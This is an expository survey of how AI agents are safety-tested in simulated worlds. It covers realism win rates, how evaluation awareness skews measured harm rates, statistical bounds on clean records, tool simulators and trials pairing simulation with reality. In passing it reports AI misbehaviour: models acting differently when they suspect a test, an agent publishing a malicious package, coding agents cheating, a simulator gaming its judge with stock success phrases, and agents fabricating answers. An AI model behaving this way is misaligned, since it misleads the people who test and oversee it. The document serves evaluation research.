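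A company choosing between two agents may only need to know which ranks higher. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of several agents in simulation with their order in reality, and runs from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed). A simulator that halved every agent's harm rate would still score 1, even though every forecast would be half the real rate. The correlation also ignores the size of the real differences between agents. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which covers models that control robots, therefore adds a measure called mean maximum rank violation, which penalises a swapped pair more heavily when the real gap between them is larger.

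*YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) shows why it matters whether a simulation is used to rank controllers or to forecast their success rates. Simulation picked the better of two robot controllers in eight of nine combinations of scene and task. In the ninth, the controllers' real success rates were 40% and 35%, so choosing the wrong one would have made little difference. But their simulated rates were 37.5% and 73.75%, which put the second controller at more than double its real rate. The eight correct picks are also weaker evidence than they seem, because every comparison used the same two controllers.

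The usual measure of how realistic a test looks is the realism win rate. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) show a language model judge one test transcript and one deployment transcript and ask which is more realistic. They repeat this with many deployment transcripts, and the win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test. The target is 50%, because a judge that can't tell the two apart will pick the test half the time. A rate of 80% would be no better than 50%, since a judge that picks the test that often can evidently tell them apart.

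The realism win rate depends on the judge as well as the test. A weak judge will score 50%, no better than chance, even on crude fakes. Menon found in *Measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* that judges favour whichever transcript comes second, so testers should show each pair in both orders.

The choice of deployment transcripts also affects the score. If they all show routine work, the judge can identify the test by picking the more dangerous situation. Kissane and colleagues found that real but harmful conversations also tend to lose against ordinary ones, so a faithful copy of a harmful conversation should score below 50%. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) addresses this by starting each test from a real session and comparing the test's win rate with that of the session it continues. Ten of its 30 comparison sessions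 contain real misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone does not mark a transcript as a test.

### How evaluation awareness distorts a measured rate

A simple formula shows how much evaluation awareness matters. Let *s* be the share of test runs that the agent takes for a test, *a* the rate of harmful behaviour in those runs and *b* the rate in the others. The measured rate is then:

*m* = *s*·*a* + (1 − *s*)·*b*

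Assume for now that the agent never mistakes real work for a test, so its harm rate in deployment is *b*. Suppose it recognises 60% of test runs, and causes harm in *a* = 1% of those and *b* = 5% of the rest. The test then measures a harm rate of 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%, about half the true rate. If the two rates are swapped, as might happen if the agent is roleplaying, the test measures 3.4% when the true rate is 1%. If *a* and *b* are equal, the measured rate is correct however many tests the agent recognises.

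Agents sometimes mistake real situations for tests, as Mythos 5 did when it published its malicious package on the real internet. If this happens in a share *t* of deployment runs, the deployment rate is *t*·*a* + (1 − *t*)·*b*, and subtracting it from the measured rate leaves an error of (*s* − *t*)(*a* − *b*). Testers can remove this error by making the test no more suspicious than real work, so that *s* equals *t*, or rule it out by showing that the belief doesn't affect behaviour. Kissane and colleagues raised the average realism win rate of their coding tests from 4.6% to 32.8% without significantly changing how often the model cheated. This would be consistent with a small difference between *a* and *b*, but they caution that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is in a test or in deployment.

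Nobody can observe *s* directly. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats the share of runs in which a model mentions a test unprompted as a lower bound on *s*, because the model may notice a test without mentioning it. The paper treats the model's ability to identify tests when asked as probably closer to an upper bound, because the model may never consider whether it is being tested while it works.

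The two can differ widely. In one group of alignment tests, Williams and colleagues found stated awareness in 26.8% of runs, while a detector asked directly identified 99.99% as tests. If a test like this measured 1% harm and *a* was 0.5%, the formula would give a *b* of about 1.2% with *s* at 26.8%, but 5.5% with *s* at 90%. As *s* approaches 100%, the test provides almost no information about *b*.

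The formula is plain arithmetic as long as *a* and *b* are just the rates in two groups of runs. Using *b* to predict the rate of harm in deployment requires the causal assumption that the runs the agent took for a test would have shown harm at rate *b* if the agent had not suspected a test. The assumption fails when something about the task causes both the suspicion and the harm.

Suppose half of the runs contain a blatant temptation, which the agent gives in to 10% of the time whether or not it suspects a test, and the other half contain none. If the agent suspects a test whenever it sees the temptation, and only then, *a* is 10% and *b* is zero. A tester who divided the runs by stated suspicion would wrongly conclude that the agent is harmless in deployment. Its belief had no effect on its behaviour, and if the same mix of situations came up in real work, it would do harm in 5% of runs,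 as it did in the test.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment, such as by implausible tool results. An agent that finds a task suspicious in a test would probably find it suspicious in deployment too, so if both have the same mix of tasks, suspicion caused by the task raises *s* and *t* together and causes no error. A fake-looking tool result raises only *s*. To find out whether *a* and *b* differ because of the agent's belief, researchers have to change that belief without changing the task, for example by adding a cue to randomly chosen runs.

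### What a clean record can rule out

Testers often hope to see no failures at all, especially when a single failure would be a disaster. Suppose that an agent fails each run independently with probability *p*. The chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n*·ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

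*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A thousand clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. For an agent that handles a million tasks a day, that could mean 3,000 failures a day. To lower that bound to one in 100,000, testers would need 300,000 clean runs. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing it, and the clean result would rule out only rates above three in a million.

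The bound also assumes the runs are independent. If the scenario largely determines whether the agent fails, a thousand runs made up of ten scenarios repeated a hundred times each may be closer to ten independent runs than to a thousand. With ten independent runs, the bound is about 26%. If the grader detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

Evaluation awareness can further weaken the evidence from a clean record. If an agent recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, only the other 10% of runs can provide evidence about the rate *b*. A thousand clean runs then provide only as much evidence as a hundred would, and the bound on *b* rises from 0.3% to 3%.

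The same arithmetic limits claims about false clearance. Even if thirty scenarios pass both in simulation and in reality, the risk of false clearance could still be almost 10%. Trials on real systems are slow and expensive, so developers seldom run enough of them to rule out a rare failure.

Testers can set limits on the rate of rare failures with fewer runs if they concentrate on dangerous situations and then correct for how rarely those situations arise, which Williams and colleagues suggest for future versions of their method. Suppose that one real task in 1,000 gives the refund agent an unguarded account. If testers run 3,000 such tasks and see no theft, the rate of theft in that situation is at most about 0.1%, so it adds at most about one in a million to the overall rate. Random sampling would need three million runs to reach the same bound. But the correction depends on an accurate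 estimate of how often the situation arises, and it covers only the dangers that the testers thought to include.

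## How test worlds are built and how closely their tools match real ones

When an agent calls a tool during a test, the result can come from the real software running in isolation, a simplified replica of it, or a language model that makes up the reply. Many test environments combine these methods.

Suppose a shop's agent calls "cancel order 1042" and then "look up order 1042". In the real shop, the cancellation changes the order's status, puts the goods back in stock and starts a refund, so the lookup shows a cancelled order. A simulated shop has to store those changes, or the second result will contradict the first.

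### Genuine software in isolation

A tester can install the shop's own order system, with a copy of its database, in a container, which holds a program together with the files and settings it needs and separates it from the rest of the computer. The cancellation then runs the same code as in the live shop and changes a row in the database, and the look-up reads that row. Nobody has to predict what the system would do, so even an unexpected call gets a realistic result.

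In a test copy of an online shop, errors mostly come from systems outside the container, such as the card processor. If a refund request gets no answer, the order might stay at "cancellation pending", a status customers of the live shop would hardly ever see. The copied database also goes out of date.

This method suits coding agents, because they work mostly with files and programs that testers can copy. SWE-bench uses it to run real open-source projects. The method doesn't work for services whose owners keep their software private, such as Instagram or an airline's booking system.

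A cyber range applies the same method to a whole network. Its designers set up several virtual machines, which are simulated computers that each run a complete operating system, and connect them like the machines in an office. They plant weaknesses, such as an outdated web server or a password in a shared file. The agent typically starts with access to one machine and has to reach a target on another. Testers check whether it retrieves the flag, or count how many steps towards it the agent completes. Each machine keeps its own state, so a password the agent changes stays changed, and a server it crashes stays down.

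A cyber range runs real software, so an attack that works on its web server should also work on the same version elsewhere. The network layout, data and people are artificial. Designers usually arrange the weaknesses to form a path to the target, which a real network may not have. If nobody on the range reads email or responds to alarms, the agent can act conspicuously without being stopped, and the test may overstate what it could do against a defended company. Building a range also takes specialist work.

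### Replicas backed by a database

A replica imitates real tools without running the software behind them. In the τ-bench shop, for example, a short Python function finds order 1042, changes its status to "cancelled" and returns a confirmation. The look-up function reads the same record, so the two results always agree.

Errors come mainly from what the programmer leaves out. Suppose the real shop refuses to cancel an order once the warehouse has started packing it, and the programmer didn't know that. The replica will cancel the order, and the look-up will confirm the cancellation. The transcript will look normal, and repeating the test won't reveal the error, because the replica behaves the same way every time.

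Programmers can miss such rules because a tool's documentation often leaves them out. For *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) built replicas of personal apps such as Instagram, Notion and the workplace app Lark by studying how the real tools behave. They opened test accounts, ran valid calls written by human annotators, and had a language model produce more calls, some of them deliberately wrong, with missing fields, numbers out of range or contradictory arguments. A language model then wrote Python code to reproduce the real tools' replies. The replicas keep their state in a structured file where, for example, each user has calendars and each calendar has events.

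To check the result, the researchers compared replicas of 14 Lark tools with 50 records of real calls, half of which had succeeded and half failed. A replica might reject a call only because its file doesn't contain the person or calendar the call mentions, so the researchers rebuilt the starting state of each real call. The replicas matched the real tools on success or failure in 47 of the 50 cases (94%).

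Simulated tools based on the documentation alone agreed with the real tools on only 29 of the 50 calls. They accepted eight of the 25 calls that the real tools had rejected, compared with one for the replicas, and rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls, compared with two. Wrongly accepted calls are probably worse for a safety test, because the run then continues from an event that could not have happened with the real tools.

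This is good evidence that testers should observe a tool before imitating it, but weaker evidence of exactly how accurate the replicas are. With 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 98%, and all 14 tools belong to one app. Rebuilding the starting state was a fair way to isolate errors in the code, but in an ordinary test the starting state is also made up and may not resemble a real person's account.

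### Language models as tools and people

In 2023 Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, which began the now common practice of testing an agent's safety with tools that a language model simulates. They gave GPT-4 a description of each tool and the record of the run so far, and had it write what the tool would have returned. Testers could therefore see how an agent handled bank transfers without a bank or any banking software. In an adversarial mode, the simulator also steered events towards situations in which the agent was likely to make a dangerous mistake. Another model then looked for failures in the transcript. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found would also be failures in the real world.

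With this method, "cancel order 1042" might return "Order cancelled, $86 refund issued", even though no database contains order 1042 and the model made up the $86. The text of the run is the only record of the simulated world's state. To answer "look up order 1042" later, the model has to find the cancellation in that text and write a consistent reply. This is fairly easy when one call directly follows the other, but if 200 calls come between them, the model may overlook the cancellation and report that the order has shipped.

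A simulator can reduce this risk by keeping a separate record of the state. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model updates a written summary of the state after every call. If the summary contains "apples in cart: 3" and the agent removes one, the model changes it to "apples in cart: 2". Gecko lets an agent rehearse a task before it uses the real tools. On one set of multi-step tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 72% of the time after rehearsing in the full system and 68% when the researchers removed the summary. However, the language model can make mistakes in the summary, and a mistake can affect every later reply.

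### Petri

Anthropic's Petri, an open-source testing tool from 2025, goes further than ToolEmu by having a language model invent the scenario as well as the tool results. A researcher writes a short instruction, for example to find out whether the target (the model under test) will hide a mistake from its employer. An auditor model then writes the target's standing instructions, makes up a set of tools and plays the user. When the target calls a tool, the auditor writes the result. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Afterwards, a judge model reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception and flattery.

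The auditor has to keep the imaginary shop consistent and create a situation that tests the target, and these two jobs can conflict. For example, it might confirm the cancellation of order 1042 and then return a look-up in which order 1043 is also missing, to see whether the target admits the error. A reader of the transcript may not be able to tell whether the auditor removed order 1043 deliberately or by mistake.

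Petri makes it quick to search for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet, because a new world can be described in a few sentences. Its scores can't be used to predict how often a model will misbehave in deployment, since the auditor steers the conversation towards misbehaviour. The companies it improvises can also look artificial, and researchers have since tried to make them more realistic.

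### Cost, coverage and consistency

The methods differ mainly in how much work comes before the test and how far testers can rely on the state during it.

| | Genuine software | Replica | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of order 1042 | The order system's own database | A database or file that the replica's code updates | The transcript, sometimes with a written summary |
| Work before the test | Obtaining, installing and isolating the software | Coding each tool and inventing the data | Describing each tool |
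| Cost of each call | Low, though a large network needs many machines | Almost nothing | At least one model response |
| Coverage | Software that testers can obtain and run | Tools that somebody has coded | Almost any tool with text output |
| Consistency | High, except where outside services are missing | High, including in its mistakes | Variable, especially in long runs |

Language models make it possible to test agents on far more tools. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) used them to generate 73,883 tools in 6,800 environments, ranging from finance to logistics. The retail and airline tests in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, have 25 tools in total. A tester can also ask a language model in plain words to simulate a rare fault, such as a disk that fills up halfway through an installation, whereas with real software someone would have to set up the fault.

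The savings in setup come with slower and more expensive runs. On simple tasks, allowing GPT-4o up to three retries in Gecko, instead of none, raised the average time per task from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds and the cost from about 1.0 to 2.6 cents. These sums are small for one task, but a safety test may need hundreds of thousands of runs.

Variable replies also make agents harder to compare. If one agent finds order 1042 cancelled and another finds it shipped, a difference in their behaviour might come from the simulator. A replica avoids this because it gives both agents the same result for the same call and state. For most testers, it is therefore better to use real code wherever they have it and a language model only for the rest.

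### OpenAI's simulator for coding agents

OpenAI took roughly this approach when it simulated the coding agent that its own staff use. As Williams and colleagues describe, the researchers started from about 120,000 recorded sessions for which they had the complete state of the code. They kept the beginning of each session and had a newer model, GPT-5.5, redo the final turn. GPT-5.4 played the tools, with four aids:

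- The original transcript contains the results that the earlier agent received. If the new agent makes the same call, the simulator can return the same result, and it can adapt the result for a similar call. The transcript also preserves faults such as a service that was down at the time, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. This aid becomes less useful as the new agent departs from the old one's path.
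- A container holds the codebase as it stood at the time of the session, including files that nobody had yet added to the version history. The simulator can run commands there and return the actual output, as long as they don't need the network or other outside state.
- A database of tool calls and responses from other sessions shows the simulator what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
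- Read-only access to network services lets the simulator find out what a request would probably have returned, without letting it change anything.

The researchers tested the simulator by measuring its realism win rate, with another copy of GPT-5.4 as the judge. The judge saw the beginning of a session and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated. The win rate was 11.6% without the four aids and 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% target. Each aid seemed to help on its own, and the benefits added up.

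The result is impressive because the two endings came from different agents as well as different tools, so the judge had more than one possible clue. But GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, and it may miss the kinds of mistakes it makes. The researchers also improved the simulator's prompt against this judge over eight rounds, while strengthening the judge's prompt in turn. A different model, or a person who uses these tools every day, might still spot the simulation. Everything before the final turn was real, so the test can't show whether the simulator could sustain a whole session.

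When GPT-5.4 redid its own recorded sessions with the simulated tools, its rates of several kinds of misbehaviour were similar to those in the real sessions. This is some evidence that the simulator leads to the right verdicts about an agent whose behaviour OpenAI has already recorded. The evidence is weaker for a new model, because the action-coverage gap applies here too.

A simulator with read-only access to the live system still has to keep track of state. With order 1042, it can look up the real order but must only simulate the cancellation. If the agent then looks the order up again, the live system will still show it as active, so the simulator has to correct that result to match the simulated cancellation. Zhang and colleagues use a similar split for τ²-bench, where 12 of the 25 tools only read data. Their system runs those for real and simulates the ones that make changes, so it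 has the same problem.

### Testing one part at a time

Most evidence about simulated tools comes from component tests, in which researchers compare individual tool results, or a judge's assessment of them, with a known correct answer. These tests require fewer resources than running complete tasks in both the simulated and real environments, and they make errors easier to trace.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether simulated tool results contain enough information to tell success from failure. They collected GPT-4o's solutions to multi-step tasks, which the benchmark's official scorer had labelled as successful or failed. A language model then judged the same solutions twice, once with results from the real tools and once with results from Gecko's simulated tools. It recognised 96.7% of the successful solutions with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones. It recognised 87.5% of the failed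 solutions in both cases.

Simulation therefore made the judge reject more good work but not pass more bad work. A safety tester would prefer that error to the opposite one. However, the failures in this test were unsuccessful attempts at ordinary tasks. A judge might have more trouble catching an agent that completes its task but causes harm along the way. Even with real tools, the judge missed one in eight failures, so better simulation alone would not have fixed its largest weakness.

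Gecko also has to reject calls that the real tool would reject. In another test, its fixed rules caught every format error, but the language model that checked whether the arguments made sense caught only 63% to 71% of the errors, depending on the model. For example, an agent may send "Apple Inc." to a share-price tool that needs the code "AAPL". If the simulator misses this mistake, it returns a price where the real tool would return an error. The agent then looks more competent than it is, and the tester never sees how it would have reacted to the error.

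Castellani and colleagues compared their simulator with 20 tools that have exact, programmed behaviour. It matched them on 151 of 161 calls (94%). Most of the mismatches occurred because the simulator and the tool checked for problems in a different order. If a call had both a bad login and a bad argument, one might return an error about the login and the other an error about the argument, and an agent could recover from either.

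In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team tried to improve simulation by training language models specifically for the task on more than 10 million recorded interactions. The models simulate seven kinds of environment: command lines, software projects, web search, general tool calls, and the screens of phones, browsers and desktop computers. The team tested them on 2,170 real interactions. Each model had to predict the result of the agent's next action from the earlier steps. GPT-5.2 then compared the prediction with the real result and rated its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness, which gave a score out of 100.

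Training raised the larger model's average score from 54.7 to 58.7, slightly above the 58.3 that GPT-5.4 scored without this training. Scores varied much more with the kind of environment. The best score by any model was 70.1 for general tool calls and 68.5 for software projects, but 37.8 for web search. A simulator can often work out a command's output from files already shown in the transcript, but not what a web page contained on a particular day. Giving the simulator read-only access to a real search engine would probably help more than using a better model.

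The judge required exact matches only where the transcript determined the answer and accepted any plausible value for things like timestamps, so these scores are not the percentage of correct results. Two other judge models ranked the simulators in nearly the same order, so comparisons between simulators are fairly reliable, even though the scores depend on the judge.

The project also revealed a risk in training a simulator to score well with a judge. During training, one model began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions because they earned higher scores. The team countered this with fixed checks that such phrases could not influence. Without those checks, a simulator that added such phrases might tell an agent that a failed cancellation had succeeded.

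### When one action changes several facts

Cancelling an order can change its status, the stock count, the customer's balance and a log of recent changes. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) found that language models are very poor at updating several such facts together. They used environments written in Python, so running the code gave the correct answer. They gave each model the complete state before a tool call, the call itself and the tool's source code. Without running the code, the model had to write the tool's reply and list every change to the state.

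The main benchmark has 400 calls from 167 environments. The researchers also built a larger set with 100 calls for each number of state changes from zero to 12. They tested seven models on it, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models got the state right at least 98% of the time when a call changed nothing, but their accuracy fell sharply when there was something to update. The table also shows the results for GLM-5, whose replies were among the most accurate.

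| Facts that change | State correct, all seven models | State correct, GLM-5 | Reply correct, GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53–81% | 71% | 95% |
| 2 | 22–39% | 36% | 93% |
| 3 | 0–30% | 27% | 91% |
| 5 | 1–6% | 5% | 85% |
| 7 | 6–24% | 24% | 78% |
| 12 | 0–10% | 2% | 56% |

With five changes, GLM-5 wrote exactly the right reply 85% of the time but got the state right only 5% of the time. This is dangerous because the agent sees only the reply. It would read that order 1042 was cancelled and carry on, and the missing stock update might not matter until much later in the run.

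The scores recover slightly at seven changes. In the main benchmark, the researchers traced a similar recovery to calls that repeat one simple change, such as blocking out consecutive dates in a calendar. The difficulty seems to come more from the variety of changes than from their number. Models were especially likely to omit new records that a call should have created, such as log entries. Among failures on calls with at least three changes, they did so in 68% to 79% of the cases that required a new record.

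Some models also invented rules. In one case, the agent submitted three valid wildlife sightings. Three models rejected them for supposedly invalid latitudes, including 38.75 degrees. Another rejected them as duplicates from within the same minute, although they were more than 11 days apart. In a different case, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported that a task was already complete, although the state in its prompt listed it as "in progress".

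The scoring was harsh, since a single wrong value counted as a failure. In one example, Qwen3.5 identified all five changes but failed because its timestamp was off by 34 seconds, a difference few testers would care about. But values that depend on the moment of execution appeared in only 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes, so they can't explain most of those failures. Letting the models reason first barely helped, raising the best score on calls in the main benchmark that changed the state from 23.0% to 24.7%. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained for the job beat all seven models on calls with one to four changes, but got only 2% of calls with five right. Newer models may do better.

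These results matter most for simulating outside services whose code the testers don't have, and less for a simulator that can run the relevant code, as OpenAI's can for many commands. The benchmark may even overestimate how well models can simulate such services, because its models had access to the source code, which a simulator of a real card processor would lack.

### What component tests leave out

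Liu and colleagues gave the models a correct state before every call, the Qwen team supplied a genuine history, and Wang and colleagues rebuilt the true starting state for each call to the Lark replicas. In a full simulated run, the simulator has to continue from its own earlier results, including any mistakes, so its errors compound as an agent's do. If each result had a 94% chance of being correct and errors were independent, a run of 20 calls would be free of errors only 29% of the time.

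That calculation treats all errors alike, though most may be harmless. A missing log entry has no effect if the agent never reads the log, but a single false "refund issued" message can decide the outcome. An average over separate calls can't show which errors will affect a particular agent, and it depends on which calls the researchers chose. A GPT-4o-mini agent produced the calls in the main EnvSimBench set, and a stronger agent might issue commands that are harder to simulate.

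The agent can also react to the simulator's mistakes. Suppose "look up order 1042" returns "shipped" straight after a successful cancellation. The agent might cancel the order again, warn the customer or conclude that it is in a test. The tester would record this as the agent's behaviour, although the real shop would not have produced the contradiction that caused it.

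## Trials of the same task in simulation and in reality

A tester can fill the gaps that component tests leave by running a whole task twice, once in simulation and once in reality. In such a paired trial, the agent, the instructions and the rule for passing stay the same, and only the environment changes. The tester repeats this with many tasks and counts how often the agent passes in one environment but fails in the other.

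Running the same tasks in simulation and in reality ensures that a gap in success rates isn't caused by one set of tasks being harder. If a refund agent passes 90% of its simulated tasks and 80% of a different set in a live shop, the live tasks may have been harder. If it instead attempts the same 100 tasks in both settings, it might pass 78 in both, fail 8 in both, pass 12 only in simulation and pass 2 only in the live shop. The success rates are still 90% and 80%, but the 12-to-2 split is evidence that the simulation is easier. If neither setting were easier, those 14 tasks would split at least that unevenly, in either direction, about 1.3% of the time.

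Agents vary from run to run, so their results can differ between simulation and reality even if the two environments are identical. An agent that passes a task 75% of the time will pass one trial and fail the other in 37.5% of pairs (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). A tester can measure this variation by running some tasks twice in the same environment, or avoid it by replacing the agent with a fixed list of commands.

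### Smart lights and a camera

Zhan and colleagues mostly used fixed commands in their smart-home study. They sent the same commands to SimuHome, a public simulator, and to a real home with smart lights and door sensors. They used a camera to check the lights independently of the home's own software.

Before relying on the camera, the researchers compared the brightness of its image with the light on and off. They required the difference to be at least 20 times the usual variation between frames. Some sessions failed the checks because of midday sun or fading light at dusk.

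The main set of measurements consisted of 586 trials over nine sessions. Five sessions used physical devices, and four used the home's real software with virtual devices. Each trial could test several properties, so there were 1,070 cases in which a property passed in simulation and had a clear result on the real system. In another 20 cases, the camera was too slow to show the order in which lights changed.

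The simulator passed all 240 single-light trials on every property the researchers checked. The table lists the property for each false clearance count mentioned earlier.

| Property | Failures in the real home, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| The change was complete when the command returned | 240 |
| The software reported the new state at the time of the check | 20 |
| The camera saw the new state at the time of the check | 42 |
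| The light eventually reached the right state | 0 |

The 42 failures on camera happened when the check came within about a quarter of a second of a command to turn a light off, before the lamp had gone dark. A tester who only wants to know whether the lamp goes out would have got the right answer from the simulator every time.

The delay matters more if an agent acts immediately on the result of its check. Zhan and colleagues give the example of a house that automatically turns off its devices, including a space heater on a smart plug, when the car leaves. Some mismatches lasted much longer than a second. When someone switched on a television by other means, the home's software continued to report it as off for at least about 160 seconds.

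The researchers also tried live agents. One agent took the intended action in all 32 of its trials, and the camera recorded 12 brief failures that the simulator had marked as passes. Another took the intended action in only 23 of 32 trials, a different action in six and no action in three, so those last nine trials could not be compared. The researchers had required at least 80% of trials to match, so they did not report a failure rate for this agent. Agents that choose their own actions may often cause this problem, especially on long tasks.

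### Predicting false clearances

Zhan and colleagues then asked whether they could predict which passes would fail in reality. They sorted the earlier results by property, by the direction of the change (on or off) and by the chain of devices involved. If *k* of the *n* passes in a group had failed in the real home, they estimated the risk as:

(*k* + ½)/(*n* + 1)

The added half stops a short clean record from counting as proof of safety. Ten passes with no failures give a risk of 4.5%.

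The researchers kept this risk profile unchanged and tested it on a chain they had not yet measured with physical devices, in which a door sensor controls a lamp. The passes in this test came from the home's real software with virtual devices, so the test does not directly show how well the profile predicts SimuHome's errors. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. The average of these squared differences is the Brier score, and lower is better.

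| Forecast | 36 trials in natural light | 96 trials with curtains controlling the light |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk for every pass | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Average rate for the chain and time of check, ignoring the property | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Past delays of each device | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Fixed risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

In all 11 sessions, the profile beat the forecast that ignored the property. False clearances in this home were therefore fairly predictable, and trusting the pass was the worst option. But a simple record of each device's past delays beat the profile in seven of the eight sessions with curtains. The researchers suggest that such a record works best while conditions stay the same. The profile's 11 wins are also weaker evidence than they seem, because eight of the sessions took place on one day and six of those produced identical results.

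Zhan and colleagues also ran 160 of the single-light trials in a second simulator, S5-HES. It could not evaluate 40 of them because its clock moves in steps of 100 milliseconds and those trials needed a check after 50. Its results matched SimuHome's on the other 120, including 21 in which the camera had recorded a failure.

Requiring a pass from both simulators would have lowered the false clearance risk from 30 in 160 (18.8%) to 21 in 120 (17.5%). This small improvement came entirely from dropping the 40 trials that S5-HES could not judge. The second simulator added no independent check, probably because neither represents the time a real lamp takes to change.

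### Simulated and real tools

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) reports a pilot that compared simulated tools with real ones. Four OpenAI models each attempted the same 80 tasks twice. The real tools were a web search engine, a calculator, a sandboxed Python interpreter and access to an approved list of files. Gurram counted how often a model gave a confident answer without a successful tool call, which the paper terms fabrication.

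The models fabricated in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference of 2.2 percentage points. Gurram decided in advance to call the two equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference (real minus simulated) lay entirely within 10 points either way. The lack of a significant difference would not have been enough, since a small study can miss a large difference. The interval ran from −5.3 to +0.6 points, so the pooled results passed. The results for GPT-4.1 alone did not pass. It fabricated in 23.8% of runs with simulated tools and 15.0% with real ones, and its interval reached −15.7 points.

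The reported rates and disagreements give these totals for the 320 pairs:

| | Fabricated with real tools | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated with simulated tools | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| Did not | 13 | 263 | 276 |
| Total | 37 | 283 | 320 |

The overall rates are close, but 13 of the 37 fabrications that occurred with real tools did not occur in the matching simulated runs. Most of this disagreement probably has nothing to do with the tools, because in 23 of the 33 pairs that differed, the two runs diverged over whether to call a tool, before any tool had returned a result. A simulation can therefore estimate a rate fairly well without predicting the outcome of a particular run.

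The pilot is weak evidence that simulated tools are realistic in general. A margin of 10 points is wide for a rate of about 14%. The fabrication rate is also easy for a simulator to match, because an agent that fabricates has by definition received no successful tool result, so the quality of those results hardly matters. The pilot did not test what agents do after a realistic or unrealistic result, which matters more for a refund agent.

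### Simulated and human customers

In τ-bench, researchers can replace the simulated customer with a person and leave everything else unchanged. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 shop and airline tasks, and gave the same role to 31 language models (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026). The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, as high as 77.8%.

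The simulated customers were easier to serve. A person might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulated customer often supplied a full name, email address and order number at once. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer that gave a phone number before the agent asked for it, which removed the part of the task that tested whether the agent would ask. Simulated customers also complained less and were more polite. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's messages. Zhou and colleagues did not vary these habits separately, so the study can't show how much each one helped the agent.

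Using a more capable model does not reliably solve the problem. On a 100-point index of similarity to human customers, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Telling GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people observed in the study made some of its habits more human, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

An agent may do better or worse with simulated customers than with people, depending on the task. *Lost in Simulation* chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five attempts with simulated customers. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50% by design. With people in the United States, it was 45.2%. The two averages were close because larger differences at individual levels partly cancelled out. The agent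 succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate with simulated customers had been 60%.

Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers selected them. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so the task could be grouped with the hardest ones and the agent could then do better on a retest. This can't explain why success on other tasks fell from 60% to 39.0%, unless the agent was lucky in its first five attempts at them.

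Testing only with simulated customers would also have missed that the agent served some groups of people much worse than others. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%.

The causes of failure differed too. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but 24.5% of those with people. Human customers misunderstood the task or left out part of it more often than simulated ones. A developer who relied on the simulation might focus on the agent's tool calls when the bigger problem was its handling of confused customers.

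All the people in these studies were playing a part and had none of their own money at stake. A customer who really wants a refund may argue for longer. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. This is much cheaper than having people repeat every task and would probably catch large errors.

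### Replica and live websites

The evidence on websites is weaker because the simulated and live tasks differed. *WebChoreArena* (2025) tested agents with tedious tasks on replica websites, then wrote 70 separate tasks for live websites.

| Model | Success on replicas | Success on live websites | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% | −16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% | −12.5 |
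| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% | +2.3 |

The three models ranked in the same order on the replicas as on the live sites, but the two better models scored about a third lower on the live sites. Even the match in ranking is not very reliable, because GPT-5 completed only five more live tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a random ordering of three models would match one time in six.

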